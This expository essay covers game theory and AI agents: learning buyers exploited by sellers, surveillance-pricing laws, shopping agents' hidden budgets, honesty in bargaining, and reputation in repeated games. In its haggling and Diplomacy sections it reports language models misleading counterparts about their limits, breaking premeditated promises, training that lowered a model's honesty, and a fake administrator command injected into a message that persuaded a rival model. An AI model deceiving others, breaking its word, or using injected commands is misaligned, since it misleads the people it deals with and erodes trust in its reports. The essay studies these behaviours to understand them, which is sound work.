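Braverman and colleagues argue that a buyer who pays $1 for something worth 50 cents looks stupid only to someone who knows the whole price path. The buyer's algorithm has no information about whether the high prices will last. It also hasn't failed by its own standard, since a total gain of zero is as good as never buying, and no other fixed bid would have done better.

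However, the standard compares the buyer's results only with fixed bids. At a value of $0.50, he would have gained $50 by acting as he did at $0.25 and quitting at round 800. Braverman and colleagues therefore build a rule that resists the scheme by comparing its results at each value both with every fixed bid and with the results of playing as it would have at each lower value. A buyer with no regret of this second kind behaves, on average, as if he were in an auction where he had no reason to understate his value, and a seller can't get more from him than she would with the best fixed price. This holds even if she sees his bidding probabilities in each round before she sets the terms. He could therefore publish the rule safely, as long as his values and the draw of each bid stay private.

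A simpler precaution, never bidding more than the item is worth, helps only partly. In the example, the seller can now accept only bids of $0.50 for the first 400 rounds, then bids of $0.25 as well. When the item is worth $1, the buyer keeps bidding $0.50 to the end because that bid has earned her more so far. She earns $350.

| Buyer's learning rule | Most the seller can earn in 1,200 rounds |
|---|---|
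| Also compares itself with its play at lower values | About $300 |
| Mean-based, never bids above its value | About $350 |
| Mean-based, with no such limit | Almost $600 |

Adding more buyers doesn't necessarily protect them. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) presents an auction that takes the full expected value from several mean-based buyers. The seller needs to know only that each buyer's algorithm is mean-based, so keeping the code secret doesn't protect a buyer who is known to use an off-the-shelf learning rule of this type.

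### Prices set from personal data

Shops and websites often recognise returning customers, so the two-period sale is common. *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Customer Recognition* (Fudenberg and Villas-Boas, 2005) surveys the theory of prices that depend on a customer's past purchases. Companies can now use much more than purchase records.

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published initial findings on what critics call surveillance pricing. The information came from six companies that Today's General Counsel describes as providers of tools for tailoring prices, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey. According to the FTC, retailers can track a shopper's location, mouse movements and abandoned shopping carts and use them to set prices. In one example, a website identifies a shopper as a new parent and shows more expensive baby thermometers first.

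This example and all the other use cases in the staff paper were hypothetical, according to the law firm BCLP in *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025). Commissioner Andrew Ferguson dissented from the early release, partly because the staff had not yet established how the practice affects prices. The findings are good evidence that sellers can learn about their customers in this way, but much weaker evidence of how often customers pay more as a result.

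Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit alleging that customers saw lower prices in the parking lot than inside the store. In 2025, a San Francisco news outlet changed its browser's location and found that the same New York hotel rooms cost less for customers in the Midwest and Phoenix than for customers in San Francisco. But Smalley writes that public evidence of such pricing was still limited in November 2026. In October 2026, the FTC had ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash and Walmart, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

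Lawmakers have acted before these questions are answered. In 2025, New York State began requiring companies to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. New Jersey, Connecticut, Maryland and Seattle have since banned the practice, and in November 2026 the New York City Council voted 44 to 5 for a ban with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. New York's legislature passed a statewide ban in June, but the governor had not signed it by mid-November. New Jersey's law applies to groceries and covers data collected online and from cameras and sensors in shops, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). The law also halts new electronic shelf labels for a year, as PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026) reports.

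A disclosure law and a ban should have different effects. A notice tells customers that the seller is trying to learn what they are willing to pay, which the warehouse trials suggest many would not otherwise realise. Those who can will start to hide it. A ban restricts the seller instead, and gives her the commitment she lacked in the two-period sale.

Customers don't always gain from the ban. Suppose half of the seller's many customers value her service at 10 and half at 4, and she has to charge them all the same price. She charges 10 in both periods, since selling to half of them at 10 earns more than selling to everyone at 4. The low-value customers don't buy, and the high-value customers keep nothing, just as if she could read them. Without the ban, high-value customers who were good at hiding would each have kept 3. But if only 30% of customers have the high value, she earns more by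 charging 4, and each high-value customer keeps 9 over the two periods, whereas they would keep nothing if she could read them.

### Shopping agents with a limit to hide

An AI agent that shops for someone usually has to know its owner's reservation price, as the agents in Project Deal did. The most valuable secret in the negotiation is therefore in the text the agent processes every round. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for buyer agents, forbids the agent from revealing the reservation price or any hidden reasoning in messages to the seller. It also requires the agent to infer the seller's private limit from the seller's language and price changes, and a capable seller can infer the buyer's limit in the same way. The buyer's offers may only go up from round to round, so the seller learns from each new offer that the buyer can pay at least that much.

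An example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) shows how much more a buyer's reasoning reveals than its bid. An AI seller with a list price of $34.99 faces three buyers at once. One buyer notes privately that its budget is $38.37 and opens at $10.45, which it thinks leaves room to negotiate. Another has a budget of $25.83. The seller sees only the bids, so it picks the first buyer, whose bid is highest, and asks for the list price. If it could read the buyers' reasoning, it would know that the first buyer can pay the list price and the second can't.

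How much a buyer loses when its budget leaks depends on how far that budget exceeds the lowest price the seller would accept. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had nine language models bargain over 50 products as both buyers and sellers, with buyers' budgets ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale price. A seller who learns that the buyer has the largest budget can refuse any discount, while one who learns that the buyer has the smallest finds out only that no profitable deal is possible. According to *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), the study documented overspending and anomalous purchases by the agents, so a buyer's agent can lose its owner's money even if no one learns its budget.

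In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the buyer knows whether demand for the product will be high or low, but the seller has to bargain without knowing. Rational agents should agree within two rounds, because the seller can design offers that a buyer expecting high demand will answer differently from one expecting low demand. The agents can also send each other messages in ordinary language, and a careless buyer may reveal the level of demand in those too.

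An owner can reduce the damage by giving the agent a lower limit than the true one. A leak then reveals only the lower figure, but the owner loses any deal priced between the two. This works less well if the agent has to answer truthfully when the seller asks whether its owner might go higher.

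## Honest agents in Diplomacy and in haggling

People who ask for an honest agent may mean one that never states a falsehood, one that keeps its promises, or one that answers every question truthfully. These commitments disadvantage the agent to very different degrees. For example, a shopping agent's owner might be willing to pay up to $100 for a bicycle that the seller would let go for as little as $60.

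If the agent never states a falsehood, it can't claim that its budget is $75. It can still open at $65 or change the subject. It loses whatever the bluff would have saved, which isn't much if the seller expects buyers to bluff and ignores what they say about their budgets.

Keeping promises is a disadvantage only when breaking one would be more profitable. In the trust game between Alice and Bobble, Bobble gains $25,000 by managing Alice's savings as agreed and $150,000 by stealing them. Keeping its word would cost Bobble $125,000 if Alice would have trusted it anyway, but she wouldn't have. If she knew that Bobble always kept its word, she could hand over the money without paying for an inspection.

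An honest buyer that answers every question can lose its whole gain from the trade. Suppose the most it will pay is $100. If the seller knows that this limit is a whole-dollar amount between $1 and $128, the seller can find it with seven yes-or-no questions and then ask for exactly $100.

The loss is smaller if the other side has to answer too. In 1983, Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a rule under which a buyer and a seller each write down a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two. Suppose each side's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and only that side knows it. In the best-known equilibrium, buyers write down less than their limit (unless it is very low) and sellers more (unless it is very high), so they trade only if the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's. Their average gains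 per meeting, counting meetings without a trade as zero, are:

| What they do | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow the equilibrium | $7.03 | $7.03 |
| Both write down their true limits | $8.33 | $8.33 |
| Only the seller writes down her true limit, and the buyer expects this | $3.70 | $11.11 |
| The seller tells the buyer her true limit before he writes | 0 | $16.67 |

Two truthful traders do better than two strategic ones because they never miss a profitable trade. A truthful trader who meets a strategic one loses nearly half of the equilibrium gain, or all of it if the truthful trader has to speak first.

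### When silence gives the answer

An agent that refuses to discuss its budget tells no lies, but its silence can still reveal the budget, as the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981.

Suppose a company sells software that costs it nothing to copy. Its customers have budgets of $20, $40, $60, $80 or $100, in equal numbers, and can prove what they have. The price is usually half of what the seller thinks the customer can pay. If nobody proves their budget, the seller goes by the average of $60, and the price is $30. A customer with $20 can't afford that, but could buy for $10 by proving his budget. A customer with $40 could pay $20 by doing the same. Once these customers have proved their budgets, the seller knows that anyone who hasn't has at least $60.

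| Customers still silent | Price for silent customers | Who now gains by proving their budget | Their new price |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | $30 | $20 and $40 | $10 and $20 |
| $60, $80 and $100 | $40 | $60 | $30 |
| $80 and $100 | $45 | $80 | $40 |
| $100 | $50 | Nobody | |

The richest customer stays silent and ends up paying $50. The process can't stop earlier, because the poorest member of any silent group has less than the group's average and so gets a lower price by speaking up. Economists call this unravelling. *The Kind of Silence* (2022), a model of company disclosures, describes the same pressure in financial markets, where investors mark down a firm that withholds information and the firm can restore its value by disclosing everything.

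Most customers would need something like a bank statement to prove their budget, but an agent with a reputation for never stating a falsehood can prove it just by stating it. If its budget were only $20, it could say so and the seller would believe it, so the seller will wonder why it hasn't. A known liar's silence reveals nothing, since a liar would claim to have only $20 whatever its budget. A truthful agent may therefore be unable to hide its budget even if it never answers a question.

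Unravelling doesn't happen if the seller can't check what customers say and has no reason to believe them. It can also stop early if proof is expensive. If proving a budget cost $6, the customer with $80 would pay $46 in all, so he would rather stay silent and pay $45. At a cost of $15, nobody would prove anything. But this doesn't protect an agent whose word is proof, because it can prove its budget for free by stating it.

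Another way to stop unravelling is for some of the silent parties to have nothing to report. *With a Grain of Salt* (2023) uses the economist Ronald Dye's 1985 framework, in which investors can't tell a manager who has no news from one who is hiding bad news. In the software example, suppose half the customers send agents that don't know their owners' budgets. An agent with $80 or $100 to spend can then stay silent, hide among them and pay about $34. Hiding works in Dye's framework because a manager with no news can't credibly say so, but a truthful agent can. If the agents that don't know their budgets say so, they get the $30 price, and the seller again knows that the silent ones are hiding something.

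A truthful agent's best protection is a fixed policy of never answering questions about its owner's budget. The seller then charges everyone $30. An owner whose budget varies from one purchase to the next gains $32 on average, compared with $30 if the agent always discloses. But on days when she has only $20 or $40, she would gain by letting the agent disclose her budget. If the seller knows she makes such exceptions, her silence on other days starts to reveal her budget. Customers whose budgets are always low will prefer a different agent from the start.

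### Language models that haggle

In practice, language models mislead each other without necessarily gaining from it. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models each bargain with a copy of itself over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The games used Chatterjee and Samuelson's rule with up to six rounds, and each offer came with a free-form message. In some games, only one side knew the other's limit. Another language model then rated the informed side's honesty about its own limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for being fully helpful even against its own interest.

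The informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. In a game where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller named a minimum price about $1 above its real one. Game theory predicts that the informed side will capture most of the gains from trade, but all five models got less than half when they were the informed side:

| Model | Share when it is an informed seller | Share when it is an informed buyer |
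|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% |

The uninformed side opened with a price beyond the other's true limit in about two-thirds of games, because it didn't know what that limit was. The informed side, which could see that a deal was possible, tended to give way. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this to Schelling's point that weakness can be a strength in bargaining.

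The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit, with no reward for deception. Training it as a seller lowered its honesty score by up to 0.72 points and raised its prices. One version of the seller charged more, on average, than the goods were worth to the buyer. A version trained as a buyer got lower prices, but this advantage nearly vanished when the researchers removed the messages. The buyer's profit therefore seems to have come from its messages, though not necessarily from the misleading parts. When one model learned both roles by bargaining with itself, it closed fewer deals and the two sides' combined gains fell.

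These results don't show how an honest agent would have done against a dishonest one. *Evolving Deception* (2026) comes closer to testing this because it changes only the agents' instructions. In its bidding contests, permission to deceive made GPT-5's messages more deceptive but didn't help the agents win more often. In contests with several rounds, one group of strong models won 80% of the time when the instructions didn't mention deception and 66% when they allowed it. But the agents deceived in most cases even without permission, so the study compares deceptive agents with more deceptive ones.

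*PieArena* (2026) finds that, across 3,270 negotiations, negotiators who lied more than the other side tended to get a slightly larger share of the gains, about 3 percentage points more for one extra lie per message. Those with a better reputation than the other side tended to get a smaller share. These correlations cover only completed deals, so they leave out any deals that lying prevented, and they can't show whether lying caused the larger shares.

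### Diplomacy

In haggling, an honest agent mainly risks revealing its limit. In the board game Diplomacy, whether it keeps its promises matters more. Seven powers compete for Europe in 1901, and the first to hold 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. Players negotiate, then secretly write orders that take effect at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move, carry an army by sea, or support another unit and add to its strength. The game involves no luck, and a player often needs an ally's support to win a battle, so the result depends heavily on whether the ally keeps its word.

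In *AI Diplomacy*, which the online publication Every launched in June 2025, 18 language models played in groups of seven, each sending up to five messages per negotiation phase. According to Every, the models that did best had learned to lie and betray. OpenAI's o3 schemed and manipulated other players, while Claude models often held out for peace when they could have tried to win.

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, a later, peer-reviewed version, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. The games ran to the in-game year 1925 at the latest, with three rounds of negotiation per turn. Models scored points for surviving, holding supply centres and winning early. The best scores went to o3 and Kimi-K2.

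For four of the models, the researchers also used GPT-4o to pick out promises and check them against the orders that followed, in eight games each. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the fewest, 35% on average, and Kimi-K2 the most, 51%. The rates also depended on the kind of promise:

| Model | Stay neutral | Not attack, or help defend | Attack together | Support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% |
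| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral-Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi-K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% |

A promise to stay neutral is easier to keep than a promise of support, which ties up a unit that could be doing something else. Some of the broken promises may have been mistakes, though, because the count included failures to act and the game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid.

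Neither project shows how much a player loses by being honest. The models differed in tactical skill, aggression and other ways, and nobody tested the same model both when it had to be honest and when it was free to lie. Kimi-K2 broke the most promises of the four and scored near the top, but it might have scored just as well if it had kept more of them. Claude's preference for peace is also different from honesty, since a truthful player can still try to conquer Europe.

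Duffy and colleagues found a hint that good relations can hold a player back. Other players continued to rate o3 favourably even when it had a large army. With negotiation allowed, o3 finished less than a point ahead of Kimi-K2, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Without negotiation, it led by about three points. The researchers suspect that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its friends.

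The researchers did control honesty in one test, which covered a single round of negotiation. Turkey began as everyone's enemy, and they told the model playing it which method of persuasion to use. Lying succeeded 11% of the time, more often than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, but a sincere apology also worked better than those appeals. A fake administrator's command inserted into the message succeeded 31% of the time. The target was always Mistral-Small, and success meant only that it stopped calling Turkey an enemy, so the test doesn't show whether lying wins games.

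An earlier program, Meta's CICERO, suggests that a strong Diplomacy player can do without much deception. *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024) describes a study in which CICERO won 20 of 24 games, although it was less deceptive than the human players. Preventing it from sending messages, or limiting it to basic ones, hardly changed its scores. But its messages often had little to do with its plans, so it wasn't honest. The humans lied to it more once they realised it was an AI.

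A ban on false statements may do little if the agent is free to break promises. *So Long Sucker* reports on 162 games of a four-player game that a player can win only by eventually betraying its allies. Gemini 3 Flash won 90% of the long games. It often avoided literal falsehoods, but it offered to hold other players' chips in an "alliance bank" and return them later, then announced that the bank had closed. One commenter pointed out that the game requires betrayal but perhaps not deception. A player could offer deals that openly state the probability of a later betrayal.

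Results from games may not carry over to real negotiations, because a model may treat lying as part of playing its role. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) tried to reduce this problem by giving the same hidden-role game ten settings, most of them realistic, such as a hospital that allocates scarce resources. The players chose whether to cooperate or secretly sabotage the group. All 12 models tested were willing to lie to achieve their goals.

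### The benefits of being believed

A bargainer with a reputation for keeping its word can credibly commit to a price, which a liar can't. Suppose the agent shopping for a bicycle says, "I will pay $70 and not a dollar more." This is a promise about what the agent will do, not a false claim about its $100 limit, and the agent keeps it by walking away from any higher price. Even if the seller knows about the limit, she may still do best by accepting $70, since her minimum is $60. The agent's reputation replaces the $5,000 bet that Schelling's house buyer needed to get the same effect, though the agent also has to speak first, as in chicken. If the seller's minimum turns out to be $75, the agent has to walk away from a bicycle that the agent's owner would have been glad to buy at that price.

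Repeated dealing makes promises easier to keep. If Alice would never deal with Bobble again after being cheated, Bobble earns more by keeping its word once it expects more than six deals with her, ignoring interest. An AI model that bargains for millions of people could have a reputation to protect even if each of them buys only one bicycle. But an owner who profits from a lie bears little of the damage to the model's reputation, so the developer has more reason to protect that reputation than any single owner does.

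The evidence that language models gain these benefits is weaker than the argument for them. When four copies of Gemini played *So Long Sucker*, the alliance bank disappeared and they took turns instead, each winning about a quarter of the games. Promising to share with those who would share back also helped players in Glass's dictator game, but they couldn't break their promises because the documents they submitted determined what happened. The result therefore shows that a believable promise is valuable, but not how an agent can make its promises believable.

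Models often break non-binding promises. In the repeated games of *When Agents Lie* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 kept every commitment in Weakest Link, where a group does only as well as its least cooperative member. But it broke 62% of its commitments in Volunteer, where each player would prefer someone else to do the work. Most of the broken commitments were premeditated, because the agents' private plans already described the deviation. In a third game, Diners, Llama groups and GPT groups each broke more than 96% of their commitments, yet Llama averaged 2.99 points and GPT 2.00, so the rate of broken promises didn't determine the payoff.

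Someone other than the agent's owner may therefore have to make honesty profitable. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) cites a series of studies in which agents became less honest when honesty conflicted with profit. It proposes that operators of online marketplaces use reputation penalties to remove this conflict.

A party can also commit to honesty only in the situations where being believed matters most. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes that people list situations in which honest negotiation with an AI system would benefit both sides, and never deceive AI systems about them. Without such a policy, an AI system would have good reason to distrust a genuine offer. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* likewise argues that believable offers would allow trades that benefit both people and AI systems.

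### What OpenAI asks of its models

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models that by default they should not mislead users, developers or third parties. A seller is a third party, so a shopping agent shouldn't claim a budget of $75 when it has $100. It can probably keep quiet about the $100, because the Spec's ban on withholding information concerns what the user needs to know.

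An owner can change this default. The Spec allowed users and developers to override the rule with explicit instructions, but the model couldn't simply assume that they wanted it to lie. An owner who says "get me a good price" hasn't authorised a bluff, while one who says "tell the seller I only have $75" has. (OpenAI added that using its models to mislead others may violate its usage policies.)

Under the Spec, a model asked about confidential information should preferably refuse to answer, and should lie only if refusing would itself give the secret away. In one example, the model has confidential instructions never to use a certain word, and a user asks whether the word appears in them. The model refuses, as it would have if the word weren't there, so the refusal reveals nothing, and this is the fixed policy of silence that stops unravelling. The Spec allowed lies only to protect information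 explicitly marked as confidential, so the agent couldn't lie to protect a budget that its owner merely hoped it would be discreet about.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. The new version lists honesty and transparency among five core values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises these two as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Users can still explicitly override user-level principles, and the 2025 version put the rule against lying at that level.

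Models don't always follow these rules. *SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between developers' specifications and what their models do. In the haggling experiments, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 misled the other side about their limits. According to Miceli-Barone and colleagues' description, the prompts gave the models roles, prices and bargaining rules but did not tell them to deceive.

A seller might not believe even a model that followed the rules perfectly, because she can know which model it is without knowing whether its owner has told it to bluff. Unless she can see those instructions, she has little reason to trust its promises more than anyone else's, or to infer anything from its silence.

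## Repeated games in which doubt about the opponent keeps the peace

Doubt about an agent makes its promises less useful in bargaining, but in a repeated game that doubt can be the reason two selfish players cooperate at all.

Suppose two players play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player knows that the other is rational and cares only about its own total.

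No rounds follow round ten, so both players defect in it. Nothing they do in round nine can change that, so both defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to round eight and so on back to round one, and each player ends up with 10 instead of 30. Game theorists call this backward induction. For it to reach round one, the players' rationality must be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

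### A small chance of tit for tat

Now shorten the game to two rounds, and suppose Alice thinks that Bob plays tit for tat with probability e and otherwise always defects. She should defect in the second round whatever happens, so she has two sensible plans:

| Alice's plan | If Bob plays tit for tat | If Bob always defects | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, then defect | 3 + 5 = 8 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 7e |
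| Defect twice | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 4e |

Cooperating first is at least as good if 1 + 7e ≥ 2 + 4e, which means that e is at least 1/3.

In a longer game, a much smaller chance can be enough. Suppose the cooperative kind of Bob plays grim trigger, which means he cooperates until Alice defects and then defects for good. (Over two rounds, this is the same as tit for tat. In longer games, Alice could defect once against tit for tat and then restore cooperation, losing only 1 in total.) If Bob is a defector, Alice finds out in the first round and loses 1, however long the game is. If he is cooperative, she gains 2 in every round but the last. With n rounds, she should therefore cooperate if e is at least 1/(2n − 1), which is about 5% for ten rounds and 0.5% for a hundred.

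So far, the selfish Bob has defected from the start, but he could do better by hiding his selfishness. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) analyses a game in which Bob is either a tit-for-tat player or fully rational. If the rational Bob defects while Alice is cooperating, he gets 5 instead of 3 in that round. But a tit-for-tat player would never have done this, so his rationality becomes common knowledge, and both players defect for the rest of the game. When many rounds remain, he loses more from this than the 2 he gained.

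The rational Bob therefore imitates tit for tat until late in the game. Both kinds of Bob behave alike until then, so Alice can't tell which she has met, and her estimate stays at e. She cooperates anyway, because either kind will cooperate in return.

Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on e and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. If we leave aside equilibria that another equilibrium improves on, their formula for these payoffs implies that nobody defects while more than 3 + 6/e rounds remain. That is 63 rounds if e is 10% and 603 if it is 1%. These limits are loose. If Bob were certain to play tit for tat, the formula would allow defections in the last nine rounds, although Alice would defect only in the last.

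### What reading does to the doubt

If Alice openly reads Bob's code, e becomes either 0 or 1. In a game of 1,000 rounds that starts with e at 10%, each player expects at least about 2,870 if Bob is rational and Alice cannot read his code. If she can read it and finds that he is rational, both get 1,000. If she finds that he plays tit for tat, she gets 3,002. Her average with reading is about 1,200, so reading leaves both her and the rational Bob much worse off. It does not harm a genuine tit-for-tat player.

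The loss depends on Bob knowing that Alice has read his code. Kreps and colleagues consider a case in which Alice knows that Bob is rational, but he isn't sure that she knows. He keeps imitating tit for tat in the hope of deceiving her, and she pretends to be deceived because she benefits too. Cooperation can continue when he knows that she knows, as long as she isn't sure that he does. A secret leak of Bob's code may therefore change very little, while publishing the code ends the cooperation.

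What the players are unsure about also matters. Suppose each thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to cheating. Cooperation until the last few rounds is then possible but not guaranteed, and it requires doubt on both sides. If one player's selfish preferences become common knowledge, both players defect throughout in the only equilibrium, even if the other player's preferences remain uncertain.

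The doubt can instead be about when the game ends. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that cooperation becomes possible if the number of rounds is even slightly short of common knowledge. Code that reveals exactly when an agent will stop playing could remove that doubt too.

### The chain store

Doubt can also make threats work. In the economist Reinhard Selten's chain-store game, a company has a shop in each of, say, 20 towns. Each town has one possible competitor, and the competitors decide in turn whether to enter. With one choice of numbers for the model in Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, the payoffs in each town are:

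| What happens | Competitor | Chain store |
|---|---|---|
| The competitor stays out | 0 | 2 |
| It enters and the store shares the market | 0.5 | 0 |
| It enters and the store starts a price war | −0.5 | −1 |

In the last town, the store has no later competitors to deter, so it will share the market, and the competitor enters. A price war in the nineteenth town can't change this, so the store shares there too. By backward induction, all 20 competitors enter and the store earns nothing. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that this is odd, because even if the store had fought every competitor so far, the next one would still be sure that the store would share the market.

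Suppose instead that the competitors see a 10% chance that the store would rather fight than share. An ordinary store will now fight too, because sharing once would reveal that it is ordinary and encourage the remaining competitors to enter. The first 17 competitors foresee this and stay out, so any entry happens only in the last three towns. The ordinary store expects to earn 34 if competitors cannot read its decision procedure and 0 if they can. Unlike Alice, the competitors gain from reading it, since each of the first 17 would then get 0.5 by entering.

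The initial suspicion that the store is tough can be so small because it grows quickly when the store fights. A competitor enters only if it expects the store to share at least half the time, so if the store fights anyway, the suspicion at least doubles. A suspicion of 10% can double only three times, to 80%, which leaves room for only a few challenges. Even with an initial suspicion of 0.1%, competitors stay out while more than ten towns remain.

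Milgrom and Roberts reach a similar result when competitors are instead unsure whether the store follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting. As this doubt shrinks towards zero, price wars become vanishingly rare, but the fear of one still deters competitors.

Doubt on both sides can cause a fight instead of preventing one. Kreps and Wilson also consider a single competitor that has many chances to enter and may itself be tough. Each side keeps fighting, hoping the other is about to give in, as in a long game of chicken. In the version they solve fully, at least one of two ordinary players expects to gain nothing from the contest. If both are ordinary, publishing both decision procedures would prevent the fight.

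Kreps and Wilson suspect that a theorist could get almost any result by choosing which small doubt to give the players, and they say that game theory does not help with that choice. How much these models explain therefore depends on what real players are unsure about.

### Experiments with a known last round

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the theory by changing what people believed about their partners. Everyone made 200 choices. One group played 20 games of ten rounds, with a new partner for each game. Two other groups did the same but had a chance of meeting a computer that played tit for tat, 50% in one group and 0.1% in the other. The fourth group changed partners after every round, so nobody could build a reputation.

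Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) report in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that cooperation was highest in the group with the 50% chance of meeting a computer and lowest in the group that kept changing partners. By the end of the experiment, in all three groups that played ten-round games, more than 60% of players cooperated in the first round and fewer than 10% in the last. The 0.1% chance made no significant difference, perhaps because people already suspected that some of their human partners were cooperative.

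In the group that changed partners every round, some cooperation persisted through all 200 rounds, and Andreoni and Miller conclude that a significant number of people are simply altruistic. Reading a person's decision procedure would therefore sometimes reveal a real cooperator, though the theory treats such people as a remote possibility.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had people play 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds. In the difficult version, cheating paid more and being cheated cost more. For each combination, their formula gives the lowest probability of facing a grim-trigger partner at which playing grim trigger does as well as always defecting:

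| Game | Probability needed | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% |

Last-round cooperation in the later games was 4% or less in every version. The versions in the two middle rows require the same probability, and they had similar rates of first-round cooperation despite their different lengths. This suggests that people cooperate more in longer games because there is more to gain, not because they can't reason back through eight rounds.

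The players learned to defect earlier, but slowly. In the easy eight-round game, among pairs that got past the first round, the most common round for cooperation to break down came about one round earlier for every ten games played. Embrey and colleagues then fitted a learning model to each player and simulated many more games. Removing the most cooperative players from the simulation sped up the decline only a little, so real cooperators seem to explain only part of the cooperation. Players also revised their beliefs from game to game, which the model of Kreps and colleagues leaves out. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected the other to do and found their answers generally accurate.

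The online appendix also describes a much longer experiment by Mao and colleagues, in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. Cooperation mostly stopped declining after the first week. About 40% of the players sustained cooperation by never defecting first, even though this cost them a significant amount of money.

Cox and colleagues ran a repeated game in which one player moved first in each round, and they showed some first movers how their partner had played in an earlier experiment. If doubt were sustaining cooperation, this information should have reduced it, but cooperation rose. A record of past games reveals much less than a decision procedure does, and it may have helped cooperators recognise each other. Openness is probably less harmful in a population with many real cooperators than between two players who are certain to be selfish.

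### Conditional programs instead of doubt

Agents that can read each other may not need doubt, since they could use conditional programs. In a game of 1,000 rounds, two copies of the text-matching program from the first section would earn 3,000 each. Backward induction can't undo this arrangement, because the programs have already fixed what happens in the last round. (Two sellers could use the same method to hold a cartel together.)

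In a repeated game, cooperation can arise even if only one player reads the other's program. Suppose Bob submits a tit-for-tat program that he can't change, and Alice reads it. Her best response is to cooperate for 999 rounds and defect in the last, which earns her 3,002 and Bob 2,997. One-sided reading didn't help in the single-round game, but repetition lets Bob's program respond to Alice's moves without seeing her code.

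Both arrangements depend on a rule that binds the agent until the end of the game. If Bob's program works out its best move afresh in each round, Alice will see that it will defect in the last round, and by backward induction both will defect in every round. The same happens if Bob's owner can replace the program after Alice has read it. Similarly, a chain store with a binding program that fights every competitor would keep all 20 towns and earn 40, more than the 34 it earns when competitors are unsure what it will do. If the store instead decides in each town whether fighting is worthwhile, it earns nothing once competitors can read its program.

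Even with binding programs, mutual defection remains an equilibrium, as it does in a single round. An agent that others can read only in part may do worse than one they can read fully or not at all. If they learn that it is selfish but can't verify the rule by which it responds to them, it loses the protection of their doubt and has no credible commitment to replace it.

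## Insurance, banks and cartels: agreements that depend on shared ignorance

In the repeated games of the previous section, one player's doubt about the other's type kept both cooperating. Some agreements work only if neither party knows a certain fact when they sign, and revealing it too early can ruin the deal for both.

### Two farmers

Suppose one of two farmers will harvest 100 sacks of grain and the other none, and each is equally likely to get the harvest. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks he gets, so the first 50 sacks are worth more to him than the next 50. If the farmers agree in advance to split the harvest, each is sure of 50 sacks and a utility of √50, or about 7.07.

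Suppose a forecaster names the lucky farmer before they sign. He then has no reason to share, so he gets a utility of 10 and his neighbour gets 0. Before the announcement, each farmer expects a utility of only 5. A guaranteed 25 sacks would give him the same utility, so each would give up as much as half of his 50 sacks to keep the forecaster quiet.

The general point, which economists call the Hirshleifer effect, comes from *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971). Risk-averse people would pay someone who knows the future not to reveal it before they have traded. Once the farmers have signed a binding contract, the same announcement does no harm.

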